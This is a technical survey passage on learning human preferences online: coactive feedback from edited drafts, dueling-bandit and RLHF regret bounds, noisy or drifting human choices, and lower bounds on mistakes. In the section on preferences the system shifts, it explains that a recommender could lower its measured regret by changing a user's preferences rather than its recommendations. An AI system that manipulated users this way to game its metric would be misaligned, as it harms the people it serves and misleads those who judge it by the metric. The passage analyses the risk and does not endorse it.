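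They then tested the perceptron with simulated users on a public data set of rated Yahoo search results. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raised the regret by much less than the factor of ten that the bound allows, because simulated users often improved a ranking by more than α required. When the feedback came from the actual relevance ratings, which no weighted sum fits perfectly, the average regret levelled off above zero. For most of the run, it was lower than the regret of a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that the experimenters retrained whenever the data had grown by 10%. The perceptron took about 30 minutes and the support vector machine about 20 hours.

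The film experiment used a million ratings of 3,090 films by 6,040 users. Half of the users supplied the data used to describe each film as a list of features. For each of the other users, the perceptron recommended 1,500 films, one after another, and the simulated user answered with the *worst* film that still satisfied the definition for a given α. Even for moderate α, the average regret fell substantially within a few dozen recommendations.

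### Edited drafts from language models

Someone who edits an AI's draft usually improves it without making it ideal. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to this case. A learner scores texts, offers the draft with the highest score, and learns that the user prefers the edited version. For any sequence of prompts, its regret is at most 1/α times the sum of the slack and the learner's loss on these pairs of drafts and edits. For a perceptron, this gives the bound above. For a neural network, nobody has a comparable bound on the loss, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical bound on regret.

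The experiments used simulated users. A language model already trained for the task wrote five alternatives to each draft, and the user returned the one that improved on the draft the least. In the comparison method, the learner wrote two answers and the user picked the better one. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat the original model.

| Feedback | Summaries (7 billion weights) | Assistant answers (13 billion weights) |
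|---|---|---|
| Smallest available improvement | 67% | 59% |
| The same, with errors | 67% | 59% |
| Choice between two of the learner's answers | 56% | 54% |

In the row with errors, the user returned an alternative even if all five were worse than the draft. Late in training, this happened in more than 35% of cases for summaries and 45% for assistant answers. Part of the advantage over comparisons probably comes from the simulated user's text, which a better model wrote. A human editor may also write better than the system, though not every user does.

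*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model to copy the edited text, to prefer it to the draft, or to minimise the amount of editing. According to the paper's theory, copying leaves an error that more data cannot remove if users rarely edit a draft all the way to the ideal text. Learning from preferences avoids this error, but requires that the odds of users changing one text into another, rather than the reverse, match how much better the second text is.

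They tested this on summaries and emails with another simulated user, who had hidden wishes such as "brief" or "second person narrative". A strong user enforced every wish in each edit, while a weak user enforced only some. After training on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, each model wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table gives the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

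| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edits to the drafts | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Copying a weak user's summaries barely helped, as the theory predicts. When the edits were strong, learning from preferences alone produced worse summaries than no training, which the theory does not explain. No method was best in all four columns.

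Real users can provide useful signals even without editing. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), a model reviewed past conversations for signs of failure, such as a user rephrasing a request or getting frustrated. According to the paper's summary on Hugging Face, the share of completed tasks rose from 31% to 82% over thousands of interactions with people.

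### Better than the offer, but how much better?

Coactive learning assumes that the human improves every suboptimal recommendation, apart from the slack. Gollapudi and colleagues also studied a weaker assumption, which they call *local contextual recommendation*. The system offers a list, and the human chooses either the best option on it or one at least as good from outside it. The list must contain at least two options, because a human who sees only one can always accept it and reveal nothing about their preferences.

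This small change can greatly increase the total loss. Suppose that every day a driver can take one motorway or any of a million side roads. One side road is worth 0.8 to the driver, the motorway 0.2, and every other side road at most 0.08. If the good side road is on the system's list, the driver takes it. Otherwise they take the motorway, so the system learns only that the good road wasn't on the list. With two side roads per list, the search takes about 250,000 days on average, and the driver loses at least 0.6 on each of them. If the driver had shown their best option, the search would have ended on the first day.

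Gollapudi and colleagues proved that a set of such roads can be exponentially large in d. Total regret can therefore also be exponential in d, even if the list may be exponentially long. The coactive bound does not apply, because a driver who accepts the motorway makes up none of the shortfall, which makes the slack large every day.

Their algorithm for this feedback fills the list with its best guess and random options. With A options in total and a list of H, the random ones include the best option with a probability of about (H − 1)/A, and the regret bound is multiplied by about A/(H − 1). With 1,000 routes, four features and a list of two, Gupta and colleagues' bound of 25.5 would become 25,500.

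#### When a list helps

In *list contextual recommendation*, the system also offers several options, but the human still shows the best of all available options. The loss is the gap between that option and the best one on the list. In Gollapudi and colleagues' centroid method, how much to thicken the candidate set depends on the human's answer. They use the list to get around this problem. Their learner computes centroids for many thicknesses and offers the best option under each centroid. The total regret is of order d² log d, with a list of about 200d⁴ options.

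In 2021, this was a large improvement on the exponential bound for single recommendations. But the list has 51,200 entries when there are four features. Gupta and colleagues' learner now achieves a bound of order √d with one recommendation, so a list is no longer necessary for the best known guarantee, though it may still be convenient for users.

### Comparing two answers

Developers of language models often show people two answers and ask which is better. The theory of *contextual dueling bandits* models this. In each round, the environment supplies a new task and its options, the learner shows two of them, and the human picks one. The tasks may be adversarial, but the human's errors follow a fixed law, usually the *Bradley–Terry model*. If the human's utility for a is r(a), they prefer a to b with probability

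σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The human picks the better option 73% of the time if the two differ by 1 in utility, and 51.5% of the time for flights A and B, which differ by 0.06. The length of the utility vector now matters because it determines how noisy the answers are.

The usual regret also differs from the one used so far. It charges the learner for *both* options:

R_T = Σ (2r(a*ₜ) − r(aₜ) − r(bₜ)),

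where a*ₜ is the best option. Some papers use half of this, including *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025), which studies how to choose the pairs. If the learner shows flights A and C, it loses 0.17 by the formula above, 0.085 by the halved version, and nothing if only the better option counts, as it does for lists.

Forcing a comparison avoids the motorway trap, because the driver has to choose between two poor side roads and the answer, though noisy, depends on the hidden weights. But because of the noise, no bound on the total loss can be independent of the number of rounds, T. If two options differ in value by 1/√T, the human picks the better one only slightly more than half the time, and T answers are too few to identify it reliably. Choosing wrongly in a constant share of the rounds then produces a total loss on the order of √T. With d features,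 *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) gives a lower bound of order d√T, plus terms for delayed or corrupted feedback.

Regret that grows more slowly than T means that average regret vanishes, but the learner can still make mistakes forever. *Federated Linear Dueling Bandits* (2025) is therefore too optimistic in treating such regret as a sign that the learner will eventually show only the best option.

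When the task doesn't change, whether regret can be bounded independently of the number of rounds T depends on how regret is counted. Suppose the same N options are available in every round and one of them beats each of the others more than half the time. If both options shown count, every learner can be forced to a regret of order N log T. If only the better one counts, *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) achieves a bound that grows with N but not with T.

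#### Answers that are too predictable

Comparisons are also uninformative when one option is far better. If the options' utilities differ by 10, the human picks the better one more than 99.99% of the time, and a difference of 12 would produce almost the same choices. Older bounds therefore multiply √T by a factor that grows exponentially with B, the largest possible absolute value of the utility.

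Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, removed this factor from the term with √T. Their learner shows the option that is best under its current estimate, together with a rival that either also scores well or has an uncertain gap to the first. When both options are nearly best, the gap between them is small and the answer is informative. Charging the learner for both options thus helps the proof. For weighted sums, the regret is at most of order

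d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)²,

apart from logarithms, where σ′ is the slope of σ. The exponential factor is now in the second term, which hardly grows with T but can be enormous. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with d = 10 and B = 1 the first term overtakes it after about 800,000 rounds. With B = 5, this takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

### Arbitrary prompts or a fixed distribution

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. In its online form, the model keeps learning from new answers. Some guarantees hold for every sequence of prompts, but others assume that prompts come independently from one fixed distribution.

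| Source | Feedback | Prompts | What the bound limits | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shivaswamy and Joachims | improvement | arbitrary | regret of the answer offered | √T/α, plus slack |
| Tucker and colleagues | edited draft | arbitrary | regret of the draft | the learner's loss on pairs, divided by α, plus slack |
| Zhang and colleagues | noisy comparison | arbitrary | regret of both answers | √T, plus a term exponential in B |
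| Misra and colleagues | edited draft | fixed distribution | expected editing, with a penalty | error ε after about 1/ε² edits, if preferences are learned |
| Wang and colleagues | noisy comparison | fixed distribution | regret of one answer, with a penalty | (log T)² |

The last row comes from Wang, Hong and Wang (2026). *When Greedy Sampling Explores* studies a common form of RLHF that penalizes the model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model before this training. In each round, the learner fits a reward model to all comparisons so far, draws one answer from the policy that is optimal under that reward model, and draws the other from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy random enough to try different answers without a separate exploration rule.

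The proof shows why the prompts must come from a fixed distribution. After t − 1 comparisons, the reward model's average squared error on past prompts is of order 1/t. If the next prompt comes from the same distribution, the model's expected squared error on it is also of order 1/t, and summing over all T rounds gives a total of order log T. But if an adversary could send a kind of prompt the model has never seen, a low error on past prompts would not bound the error on the new one.

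This regret also leaves out some of what users experience. It doesn't count the reference model's answers, although users see one in every round. And it is measured against the best policy after the penalty, which may still give many bad answers. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0 equally often. If the parameter η, which is larger when the penalty is weaker, equals 1, the policy with zero regret gives the bad answer 27% of the time. With η = 10, that falls to less than once in 20,000 answers, but the factor ηe^(2η) in the bound rises from about 7 to about 5 billion. For weak penalties, Wang and colleagues have another algorithm that explores deliberately and has a bound that grows like √T.

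## Humans who err, are still learning or change their minds

A cutting method assumes that the human never errs, so one wrong demonstration can permanently break it. In the route example, the driver's weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for quiet favour the quiet route (0.3, 0.7) over the fast one (0.8, 0.1). If the driver misses a turn and ends up on the fast route, the learner treats this as a deliberate choice.

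Each possible weight vector is a point in a plane, with the weight on speed increasing to the right and the weight on quiet increasing upwards. The vectors that rate both routes equally form a line through the origin, on which speed weighs 1.2 times as much as quiet. The missed turn makes the learner delete everything above this line, including the driver's true vector, in which speed weighs only 0.75 times as much as quiet.

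Later honest choices cannot restore the true vector to the candidate set. If the driver takes the quiet route the next day, no candidate fits both days, so the learner at least detects that something is wrong. But honest choices between other routes may only narrow the ratio to between 1.2 and 1.3, leaving the learner with a more precise but wrong estimate. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, that a single false answer removes the true reward model from the candidate set and from every later one. The mistake bounds also fail, because their proofs need a neighbourhood of the true vector that every cut leaves intact.

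### Worse than the human, or worse than the best?

Once the human can err, regret can mean two things. Let zₜ be the human's actual choice and x*ₜ the best option. Then

Σ (u·x*ₜ − u·xₜ) = Σ (u·zₜ − u·xₜ) + Δ, with Δ = Σ (u·x*ₜ − u·zₜ).

The left-hand side is the regret against the best options. The first sum on the right is the regret against what the human did, and Δ is the total amount by which the human's choices fall short of the best options. If a driver's choices fall short by 0.05 per trip over 10,000 trips, Δ is 500, so a bound of 100 on the regret against those choices allows a regret of up to 600 against the best options.

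Someone deciding whether to let the system choose for the driver can use the guarantee of 100 directly, but limiting the total harm also requires knowing Δ, which nobody observes.

Most robust bounds are nevertheless measured against the human's choices, and Sakaue and colleagues explain why. If the human picks the same uninformative default in every round, the learner learns nothing about u, and its loss against the best options can grow in proportion to T. Consistent errors are just as bad, because a driver who loves quiet but always drives as if only speed mattered leaves the same record as one who loves speed.

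### Tolerating a share of false answers

One repair is to keep a reward model even if it contradicts some of the human's answers. In Xie and colleagues' *hypothesis-space batch cutting*, a human compares pairs of robot movements, and the learner processes the answers in batches of N. It assumes that at most a share γ of each batch is false and keeps every reward model that agrees with at least (1 − γ)N answers, rounded down. If a batch contains three of the driver's choices, including the missed turn, the true reward model agrees with the other two and is kept when γ = 1/3. As long as no batch exceeds the permitted share of false answers, the true reward model is never discarded.

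However, each batch then removes less, so the learner probably needs more answers. Xie and colleagues prove a limit on the number of questions only for the case where all answers are true and come from a fixed distribution. Their limit concerns how often the learned model predicts the human's true preference, so it is not a regret bound of either kind.

The experimenters tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. A program with access to the true reward stood in for the human. The experimenters flipped a random selection of its answers in each batch and set γ to the actual share flipped. The comparison method used the reward learning from PEBBLE, an earlier system. The table gives average scores under the true reward for three of the tasks.

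| Task | Planning with the true reward | PEBBLE, no false answers | Batch cutting, no false answers | PEBBLE, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walking | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

In the walking task with 20% false answers, setting γ to 30% did little harm, while setting it to zero lowered the score a lot. So it's better to set γ too high than too low.

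Real errors aren't spread evenly across batches. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being false, 32% of batches of ten would contain more than the permitted two false answers. The true reward model would then have only a 2% chance of surviving ten batches. Larger batches help because the share of false answers varies less. With batches of 100 and an allowance of 30, only 0.6% of batches would exceed the allowance. People who find certain comparisons hard may also give many false answers in a row, and no choice of batch size fixes that problem.

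### Starting again after a contradiction

A learner can also wait until the answers contradict each other and then start again. Oki and Sakaue (2026) showed in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that this works for *M-convex* option sets. A set of whole-number vectors is M-convex if, for any two members x and y and any feature i of which x has more, there is a feature j of which y has more, such that moving one unit from i to j in x and one unit from j to i in y gives two vectors that are still in the set.

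The weekly suitcase is an example, because the traveller can always swap one packed item for an available one left behind. Other examples are connecting all towns without a loop at the lowest cost, and dividing a fixed number of units among several uses. An ordinary list of flights is not an example.

In an M-convex set, an option is best exactly when no single swap improves it, so the learner needs only the order of the weights. Each suitcase shows that every packed item is worth more than every available item left behind, and the learner records these comparisons as arrows. It chooses using the centroid of all weight vectors between 0 and 1 that are consistent with the arrows. As with the restaurant rankings, every error removes at least 1/e of the remaining volume. For ten items, this allows at most 32 wrong suitcases, compared with the bound of 579 derived earlier from the margin.

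Suppose the traveller packs in a hurry, takes the umbrella and forgets the jumper, which they value more. This adds a false arrow from umbrella to jumper. When a later suitcase, packed correctly, adds the opposite arrow, the two form a cycle, so at least one choice since the last restart must have been wrong. The learner then deletes all arrows and starts again. If the traveller makes C errors, the learner restarts at most C times, which gives a regret bound of order (C + 1)·d log d. The bound depends on T only through C, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

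With ten items and three errors by the traveller, the learner packs at most about 130 suitcases that differ from the traveller's. Comparing against the best suitcases instead adds at most the loss from those three errors, so the choice of comparison hardly matters here.

The traveller's error rate matters more. Each error can lead to 33 further disagreements, so if the traveller errs once in 33 weeks, the bound allows a wrong suitcase every week. The theorem also assumes that no two items are worth exactly the same, because indifference can produce cycles without any error.

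### Taking steps instead of making cuts

Gradient descent never excludes a utility vector, so later choices can correct the estimate after a wrong choice shifts it in the wrong direction. The proof of its 2√T bound compares the learner with the human's actual choices and doesn't assume that those choices were best. The same bound therefore holds relative to the human's choices even if the human errs all the time.

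Sakaue and colleagues obtained a bound of order

d log T + √(Δ d log T),

also against the human's actual choices. They start from the online Newton step. With a learning rate η, its regret is at most of order (d log T)/η + ηV, where V is the sum of the squares of (u − pₜ)·(zₜ − xₜ). For a perfect human, these products are never negative, and V is at most a constant times their sum, so one fixed rate is enough. Errors can raise V by up to a constant times Δ, and the best rate then depends on a number that the learner doesn't know. The repair is a method called MetaGrad, which runs about log T copies with different rates and averages their estimates, with more weight on the copies that have done well. The average does almost as well as the best rate would have done.

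The new bound improves on gradient descent's only if the human is fairly reliable. With ten weights and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, it is below gradient descent's 2√T, which is 2,000, if the human loses less than about 0.025 per round. For a human who loses 0.001 per round, the new bound is about 510.

Dewasurendra gives a bound on loss relative to the *best* options. The softer multiscale vote from the film experiment has a total loss of order d + Δ, with no separate dependence on T, but it still takes a lot of computation in general.

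#### A human who only has to keep up

As with coactive feedback, the proof for the variable-metric algorithm requires only that the human's choice be at least as good as the learner's. Cai and colleagues describe a medical resident who learns from a senior physician. The senior's treatment need not be the best available, as long as it is no worse, by the senior's own standards, than the one the resident proposed. The bound of 20.8·d still holds, but it limits the shortfall relative to the senior's treatment rather than the best one.

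If the senior sometimes does worse than the resident's proposal, the algorithm needs shorter steps and a limit C, set in advance, on the total size of these violations. The bound is then of order d + C. With ten weights and at most ten arbitrary violations, Cai and colleagues' constants give a total of 485, up from 208.

The learner has to know the limit in advance because its squared step lengths have a finite sum. This property makes the bound horizon-free, but it also limits how far the estimate can ever move. Enough false answers can push the estimate so far from u that it can never get back, even if every later answer is honest. Cai and colleagues show that no choice of step sizes avoids this, and they leave open whether another method could.

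| Method | Errors it allows | Order of the bound | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | any | √T | the human's choices |
| Sakaue and colleagues | any | d log T + √(Δ d log T) | the human's choices |
| Cai and colleagues | choices worse than the learner's, up to a known limit C | d + C | the human's choices |
| Dewasurendra | any | d + Δ | the best options |
| Oki and Sakaue | C wrong choices, C unknown, M-convex sets only | (C + 1)·d log d | the human's choices |

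The tight bound of order √d is missing from the table because Sakaue proved it only for exactly optimal choices and left imperfect ones to future work.

### When the learner overtakes its supervisor

Cai and colleagues' condition becomes harder to meet as the learner improves. At first, even a careless treatment by the senior is often better than the resident's proposal, so it doesn't violate the condition. Once the resident proposes the best treatment every time, each of the senior's mistakes is a violation. A senior who makes a mistake in one case in 50 then adds 200 violations in 10,000 cases. The violations will eventually exceed any limit fixed in advance, and after that the theorem no longer provides any guarantee.

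The resident can't just ignore the senior from then on. When the two disagree, the senior may have made a mistake or may know something the resident hasn't learned yet, and the resident can't tell which from the choice alone.

Whether a learner can keep outperforming its supervisor depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Random errors partly cancel out, which may be why the vote in Dewasurendra's film experiment could beat the users' own ratings. But the learner adopts a consistent bias as a preference, because the bias doesn't cancel out.

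### Humans who are still finding out what they like

Some errors have a pattern that an AI can use to learn. For example, a person new to a streaming service tries several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that watches such a person. The person experiences the reward of each choice and improves, while the system sees only the choices.

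Suppose the same options come up every time, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the person's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T). The system can repeat the person's previous choice. In each round after the first, its regret equals the person's regret in the round before. Its first guess adds at most 1, so its total regret against the *best* option is at most 1 + f(T). If the person's total regret over 10,000 rounds is 200, the system's is at most 201.

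That only finds the person's favourite. Someone who watches thrillers every night may hate everything else or may like all genres equally, and a system can have zero regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for some people of this sort, any system's error about the full rewards grows in proportion to T. This error matters once the available films change, because knowing that someone likes thrillers best doesn't help the system choose when there are none.

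A system can learn the full rewards if the person keeps choosing worse options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. In the *Boltzmann* model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βr), where r is the person's current estimate of its reward and β measures how consistently they choose. Suppose someone picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, the estimated reward is ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 higher for thrillers than for comedies, and ln(30/10) ≈ 1.10 higher for comedies than for documentaries. With β = 2, both gaps are half as large, so the system has to know β to calculate them.

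If the person's total estimation error over T rounds grows like √T, the system's total error does too, up to a logarithmic factor. But the bound is also divided by the probability of the option the person picks least often, so if they pick it once in 1,000 rounds, the bound is 1,000 times larger.

### Preferences that drift

No finite limit on mistakes can hold if preferences keep changing. Suppose the utility vector can move a distance s per round, and one feature has a weight of 0. Over the next n rounds, this weight moves to either ns or −ns, while no task involves the feature. The learner then has to choose between two options that differ only in this feature, with values 1 and −1. It has no evidence about the direction of the change, so it chooses wrongly half the time, and each wrong choice loses 2ns. If n is just over ε/(2s), each wrong choice is an ε-mistake. The weight then drifts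 back to 0, and the cycle starts again.

This forces one ε-mistake every 2ε/s rounds on average. With ε = 0.1 and s = 0.001, that is one mistake every 200 rounds. Doubling the speed of change, s, doubles the rate of mistakes.

A complete change of mind can cause more loss when the human's preferences have many weights. In Sakaue and colleagues' lower-bound construction, each task concerns a different feature, whose weight has an unpredictable sign. If there are 100 features with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each task offers a choice between feature values of 1 and −1, the learner makes 50 mistakes on average and loses 10 in total. An adversary can repeat this after every change of mind.

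Drift also makes a person's honest old answers false. A cutting method can't return to a vector it has excluded, even if that vector now matches the person's tastes. The variable-metric algorithm has a similar problem because its estimate can move only a limited distance.

*Dynamic regret* compares each action with the best one under the weights of that round. The gradient-descent proof extends to this case if the learner keeps its estimate within the unit ball. When u moves, the squared distance between the estimate and u grows by at most four times the length of the move. If V is the total length of all moves, the best fixed step size gives

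R_T ≤ 2√(T(1 + 4V)).

At a constant speed s, the average loss is eventually at most about 4√s per round, or 0.13 for s = 0.001. To choose the step size that gives this bound, the learner needs an estimate of V in advance.

*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Cha, 2025) gives a bound of order √T(1 + V) for a related problem, in which an observer infers changing priorities from decisions such as how a hospital allocates its beds. If priorities drift at a constant speed, V grows in proportion to T, so the bound grows faster than T. The bound is informative only if V stays well below √T, as it does when priorities change rarely or settle down.

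### Preferences that the system shifts

In the theorems for a fixed u, an adversarial task sequence may depend on everything the learner has done, but the person's preferences may not. In practice, the learner's actions might change those preferences. Suppose an app keeps sending the driver along the fast route, and after some months the driver gets used to the noise. Their weights are now 0.8 for speed and 0.6 for quiet, so the fast route is worth 0.70 and the quiet one 0.66.

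The app's recommendation has zero regret under the new weights, but under the old ones its regret is 0.18 per trip, or 180 over 1,000 trips. Dynamic regret uses the new weights, so a system can lower its measured regret by changing the person's preferences instead of its recommendations. An algorithm that only fits past choices does not choose recommendations in order to change preferences, but the bound has no term that would penalize such a change if it happened.

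Always using the old weights isn't a good answer either. The person who discovers thrillers on a streaming service has changed through experience too, and few people would want the system to keep relying on their first guess about what they like. Anyone who relies on a regret bound has to decide which of the person's preferences should count, and record those preferences before the system has had time to influence them.

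## Errors that no learner can avoid

The caps in the earlier sections don't rule out a learner that avoids errors altogether, but researchers have also proved *lower bounds* that do. A lower bound is a minimum number of mistakes, or amount of loss, that every learner must expect on some sequence of tasks.

### A new feature in every round

The simplest lower bound on errors uses the same construction as the earlier result about a complete change of mind. Every task concerns a new feature, and a coin toss decides whether the person likes or dislikes it. With d features, each weight is 1/√d or −1/√d, so the utility vector has length 1. In each round, the learner chooses between values of +1 and −1 for the new feature, with all other features at zero.

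Before round i, the human's choices have revealed only the first i − 1 signs. The tosses are independent, so these signs give no information about the next one, and any learner picks the wrong option with probability 1/2. A wrong pick loses 2/√d, so the expected loss is 1/√d per round and √d over d rounds. Later rounds cannot reduce the total. Since √d is an average over all outcomes of the tosses, at least one set of signs gives the learner a loss of √d or more. Sakaue gives this proof, and Gupta and colleagues' upper bound of 12.75√d is within a factor of 13 of this lower bound.

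Dewasurendra gives a lower bound of d/2 when every wrong pick has a loss of 1. Both lower bounds describe the same d/2 mistakes but assign a different loss to each mistake.

The adversary doesn't need to know anything about the learner and can write the list of tasks in advance. It doesn't have to be hostile, since the same errors arise with any person whose tastes cannot be predicted from one another.

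The adversary must control the content of each task, because each task has to isolate a single feature. If the options in round 1 also contained slightly more or less of every other feature, in all combinations, the human's first choice would reveal every sign at once. Sakaue adapted the construction from Sakaue and colleagues, who left open whether a similar lower bound holds when the options in every task vary in all directions.

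Luck makes little difference when there are many features. With 100 features, the number of wrong guesses has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, so it falls below 35 only about once in 1,000 runs. Tuning the learner doesn't reduce the average number of errors across the 2ᵈ possible people, because a learner that guesses right more often for some of them guesses wrong more often for others.

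### Asking about the same feature again

Knowing that someone likes a feature does not settle how much they would give up for it. Amin and colleagues used this to prove a higher lower bound on errors, which also depends on the tolerance ε. Each weight θⱼ is now a random number between −1 and 1. In every task, the learner either takes one unit of some feature j, along with a known task reward Rⱼ, or takes nothing. It should take the feature if θⱼ + Rⱼ is positive. When Rⱼ is negative, taking the feature means giving up that much task reward.

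The adversary goes through all d features in phases.

1. In the first phase every Rⱼ is 0, so the learner has to guess the sign of each weight.
2. If a weight turned out to be positive, it lies between 0 and 1, and the second phase sets its price at 1/2. If it was negative, the adversary offers a reward of 1/2 instead.
3. Each later phase again puts the question in the middle of the range that is left.

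The weight is equally likely to lie on either side of the middle of its range, so the learner is wrong half the time. A wrong answer counts as an ε-mistake only if the weight is more than ε from the price, because otherwise the loss is too small. While the range is wide enough, each question produces an ε-mistake with probability at least 1/4, so the learner makes at least d/4 of them per phase on average.

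The human reacts only to ε-mistakes, so the learner's information doesn't always halve the range exactly. Amin and colleagues correct for this and still find log₂(2/(5ε)) phases, rounded down. That gives the following numbers of expected mistakes, next to the caps for the exact centroid:

| | d = 10, ε = 0.1 | d = 10, ε = 0.01 | d = 100, ε = 0.1 | d = 100, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for every learner | 5 | 12.5 | 50 | 125 |
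| Cap for the exact centroid | 80 | 131 | 804 | 1,306 |

Floor and cap both grow like d·log(1/ε), and the remaining gap is a factor of 10 to 16.

This adversary must track the human's reactions, which the learner also sees, and control the task rewards precisely. It does not need to know the true weights or the learner's next guess. In ordinary life, prices seldom stay close to a traveller's exact valuation, though a seller who experiments to find out what a customer will pay may produce a similar sequence. The first lower bound requires much less, so it is the one to expect in practice.

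### New features can arrive late

Any learner makes, on average, about half a mistake for each preference that matters, has never been revealed and could go either way. A preference matters if getting it wrong would make the result of some task worse by more than ε. Better algorithms and more computing power cannot reduce this number, because the data doesn't contain the missing information.

The learner makes these mistakes while a feature is still new to it, which can happen late in deployment. Suppose a travel assistant faces 100 such features and 20 of them come up in the first year. It makes about 10 unavoidable mistakes that year. If all 20 features appeared by June, it may then make no errors until December. Those error-free months are no evidence of how it will handle the other 80 features, which will still lead to about 40 mistakes.

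Those features can appear late even if no adversary holds them back. Suppose each of the 80 has a 10% chance of appearing in each later year. Then about 8 new features appear in the second year and lead to about 4 mistakes. Ten years after the first, about 28 features still haven't appeared, and about 14 mistakes are still to come. These may happen on a first trip with a baby or in a wheelchair. A longer trial period helps only to the extent that new features appear during it, and if a late error is irreversible, the learner learns from it too late to prevent the harm.

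### Preferences with no finite bound

The number of unavoidable errors is finite with d weights and a tolerance ε, but without a tolerance it can be infinite even for a single unknown number. An example is the most the traveller would pay for a direct flight, which may lie anywhere between $0 and $400.

| Surcharge | Assistant predicts | Traveller | Ceiling lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | pays | refuses | $0 and $200 |
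| $100 | refuses | pays | $100 and $200 |
| $150 | pays | refuses | $100 and $150 |
| $125 | refuses | pays | $125 and $150 |

The adversary can repeat this forever, because there is always another number between the two ends. The mistake tree therefore has no maximum depth, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Real prices come in whole cents, so an adversary can force only a finite number of mistakes. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) derives a limit of log₂(B/τ) − 1 mistakes, rounded down, for an adversary that can place its questions only with a precision of τ in a range of length B. With a precision of half a cent and a range of $400, the limit is 15 mistakes. If the traveller instead accepts departures within one window of the day, both ends of the window are unknown. An adversary can then force 11 mistakes with 96 possible departure times, by the formula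 in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, and doubling the number of times adds two more.

The total loss can still be finite, as with the endless small errors described earlier. It never exceeds $400 if a wrong prediction costs only the difference between the surcharge and the ceiling. But if the traveller cancels the whole trip whenever the surcharge is a cent too high, a small error is as bad as a large one, and a tolerance ε makes no sense.

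Some classes fall in between, with a finite number of mistakes for every traveller but no single cap that holds for all of them. For example, suppose the ceiling can be any whole number of dollars. An assistant that predicts "refuses" for any surcharge above the highest one accepted so far makes at most one mistake per dollar of the ceiling. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) gives another such class.

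Plaut and colleagues note that if the class is unrestricted, an adversary can set the right answers at random. This is the same argument that gave the first lower bound on errors, with a new feature in every round and no limit on the number of features.

#### Knowing the tasks in advance

The learner in these games does not know which tasks are coming or what the right answers are. If it saw the full list of tasks beforehand, it would be uncertain only about the answers. For yes-or-no questions about a weighted sum, *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) reports that seeing the list beforehand reduces the worst-case number of mistakes from order T to order log T.

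The ceiling example shows where the logarithm comes from. In *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023), the adversary announces its whole list of questions in advance, but in an order chosen to cause mistakes: first the midpoint, then the two quarter points, then the four odd eighths, and so on. At each level, exactly one question falls inside the range that is still open, and the adversary can make the learner's answer to it wrong. With 1,023 surcharges there are ten levels, so the adversary can force ten mistakes. It can't force more, because 1,023 surcharges allow only 1,024 patterns of answers, and the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes on those.

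### Adversaries with limited aim

The endless game needs questions that fall in an ever smaller gap, and few environments produce them so precisely. A *smoothed adversary* chooses a probability distribution, and the task is drawn at random from it. The distribution may give any set of tasks at most 1/σ times the probability that a uniform draw would give it. With σ = 1, all tasks are uniformly random, and as σ approaches 0, the adversary regains full control. For surcharges between $0 and $400 and σ = 0.01, the narrowest range the adversary can choose is $4 wide. Once the gap around the ceiling has shrunk to 4 cents, a surcharge falls in it at most 1% of the time.

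*Online Learning* (2011) proposed this model with thresholds such as the ceiling in mind. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, settled what a class must satisfy if the adversary can react to everything that has happened so far. The relevant measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v, the largest number of tasks for which the class allows every combination of answers. For ceilings v is 1, because nobody with a ceiling refuses $100 and pays $200. Apart from smaller logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most of order

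√(T·v·ln(T/(vσ))) + v·ln(T/(vσ)).

The proof replaces the infinite class by a finite one and then shows that the adversary can't exploit the difference.

1. Choose a finite sample of candidates such that every ceiling agrees with a sampled one on all but a small share δ of surcharges. At most (41/δ)ᵛ candidates are enough, which is where the VC dimension comes in. A weighted vote among them has a regret of order √(T·v·ln(1/δ)).
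2. The true ceiling and its nearest sampled neighbour still disagree on a small region. For any one region fixed in advance, the adversary hits it with a probability of at most δ/σ per round.
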